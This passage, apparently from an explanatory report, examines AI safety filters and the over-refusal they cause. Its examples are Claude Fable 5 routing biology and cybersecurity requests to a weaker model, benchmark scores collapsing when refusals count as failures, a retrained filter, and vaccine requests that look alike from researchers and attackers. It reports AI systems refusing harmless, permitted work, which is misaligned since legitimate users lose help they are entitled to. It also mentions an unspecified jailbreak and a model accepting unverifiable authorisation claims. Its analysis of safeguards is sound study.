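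A low average refusal rate, like average accuracy on the bird images, can hide poor service to a small group. Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, and found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

### When a safeguard covers a whole subject

The harm to ordinary use was much greater for biologists who used Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's filters flagged a request about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, Anthropic's own apps passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate work would also go to the weaker model (*Anthropic releases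 Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected independent tests. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, one that let Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable 5 refused and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, mixed professional tasks | 75.14% | 74.92% |
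| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The safeguard barely changed the average across professional tasks, but Fable 5 refused nearly every question about biology and cybersecurity. The 38-point gap on the science exam comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Users whose software automatically switches to Opus 4.8, the weaker model, would hardly notice the refusals on this exam, but other users would get no answer to those questions.

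Neither column shows how well the same model would have done without filters, because independent testers had no access to Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that when Anthropic compared Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5 scored slightly lower on some tests because of the switches to Opus 4.8. Anthropic described breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

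Anthropic suspended access to both models soon after launch and restored Fable 5 in July with another filter. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that in over 99% of cases the filter blocked the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. This figure covers one known technique, and attackers can look for others. Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, warned that the filter might also block harmless requests.

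In August, Anthropic retrained its biology filter with more detailed rules about harmless uses. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Much of the original over-refusal therefore came from Anthropic's choice to release the model before a more precise filter was ready. The company checked that the new filter still generally triggered on dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no attack success rates from before and after the change. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a more lenient threshold rather than a better filter.

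Some models refuse too much even without a separate filter. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in a coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. By contrast, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled single harmful requests well and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. These models differ in many ways, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of safety training.

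### The same words from different people

A better filter cannot remove every conflict, because a request may be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the same pathogen the vaccine protects against. If a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack send identical requests, a filter that uses only the text has to treat them alike. The trade-off is inherent for any filter limited to that information, as in the earlier example of the same photograph needing different labels in two countries.

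Information about the user can ease the trade-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one set of weights with two levels of safeguards. Only people and organisations that the company has vetted can use the more permissive level. Vetting adds delay and paperwork, and leaves out legitimate researchers who have not applied or do not qualify.

A user's claim to be authorised is a poor substitute for vetting, since an attacker can make the same claim. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.
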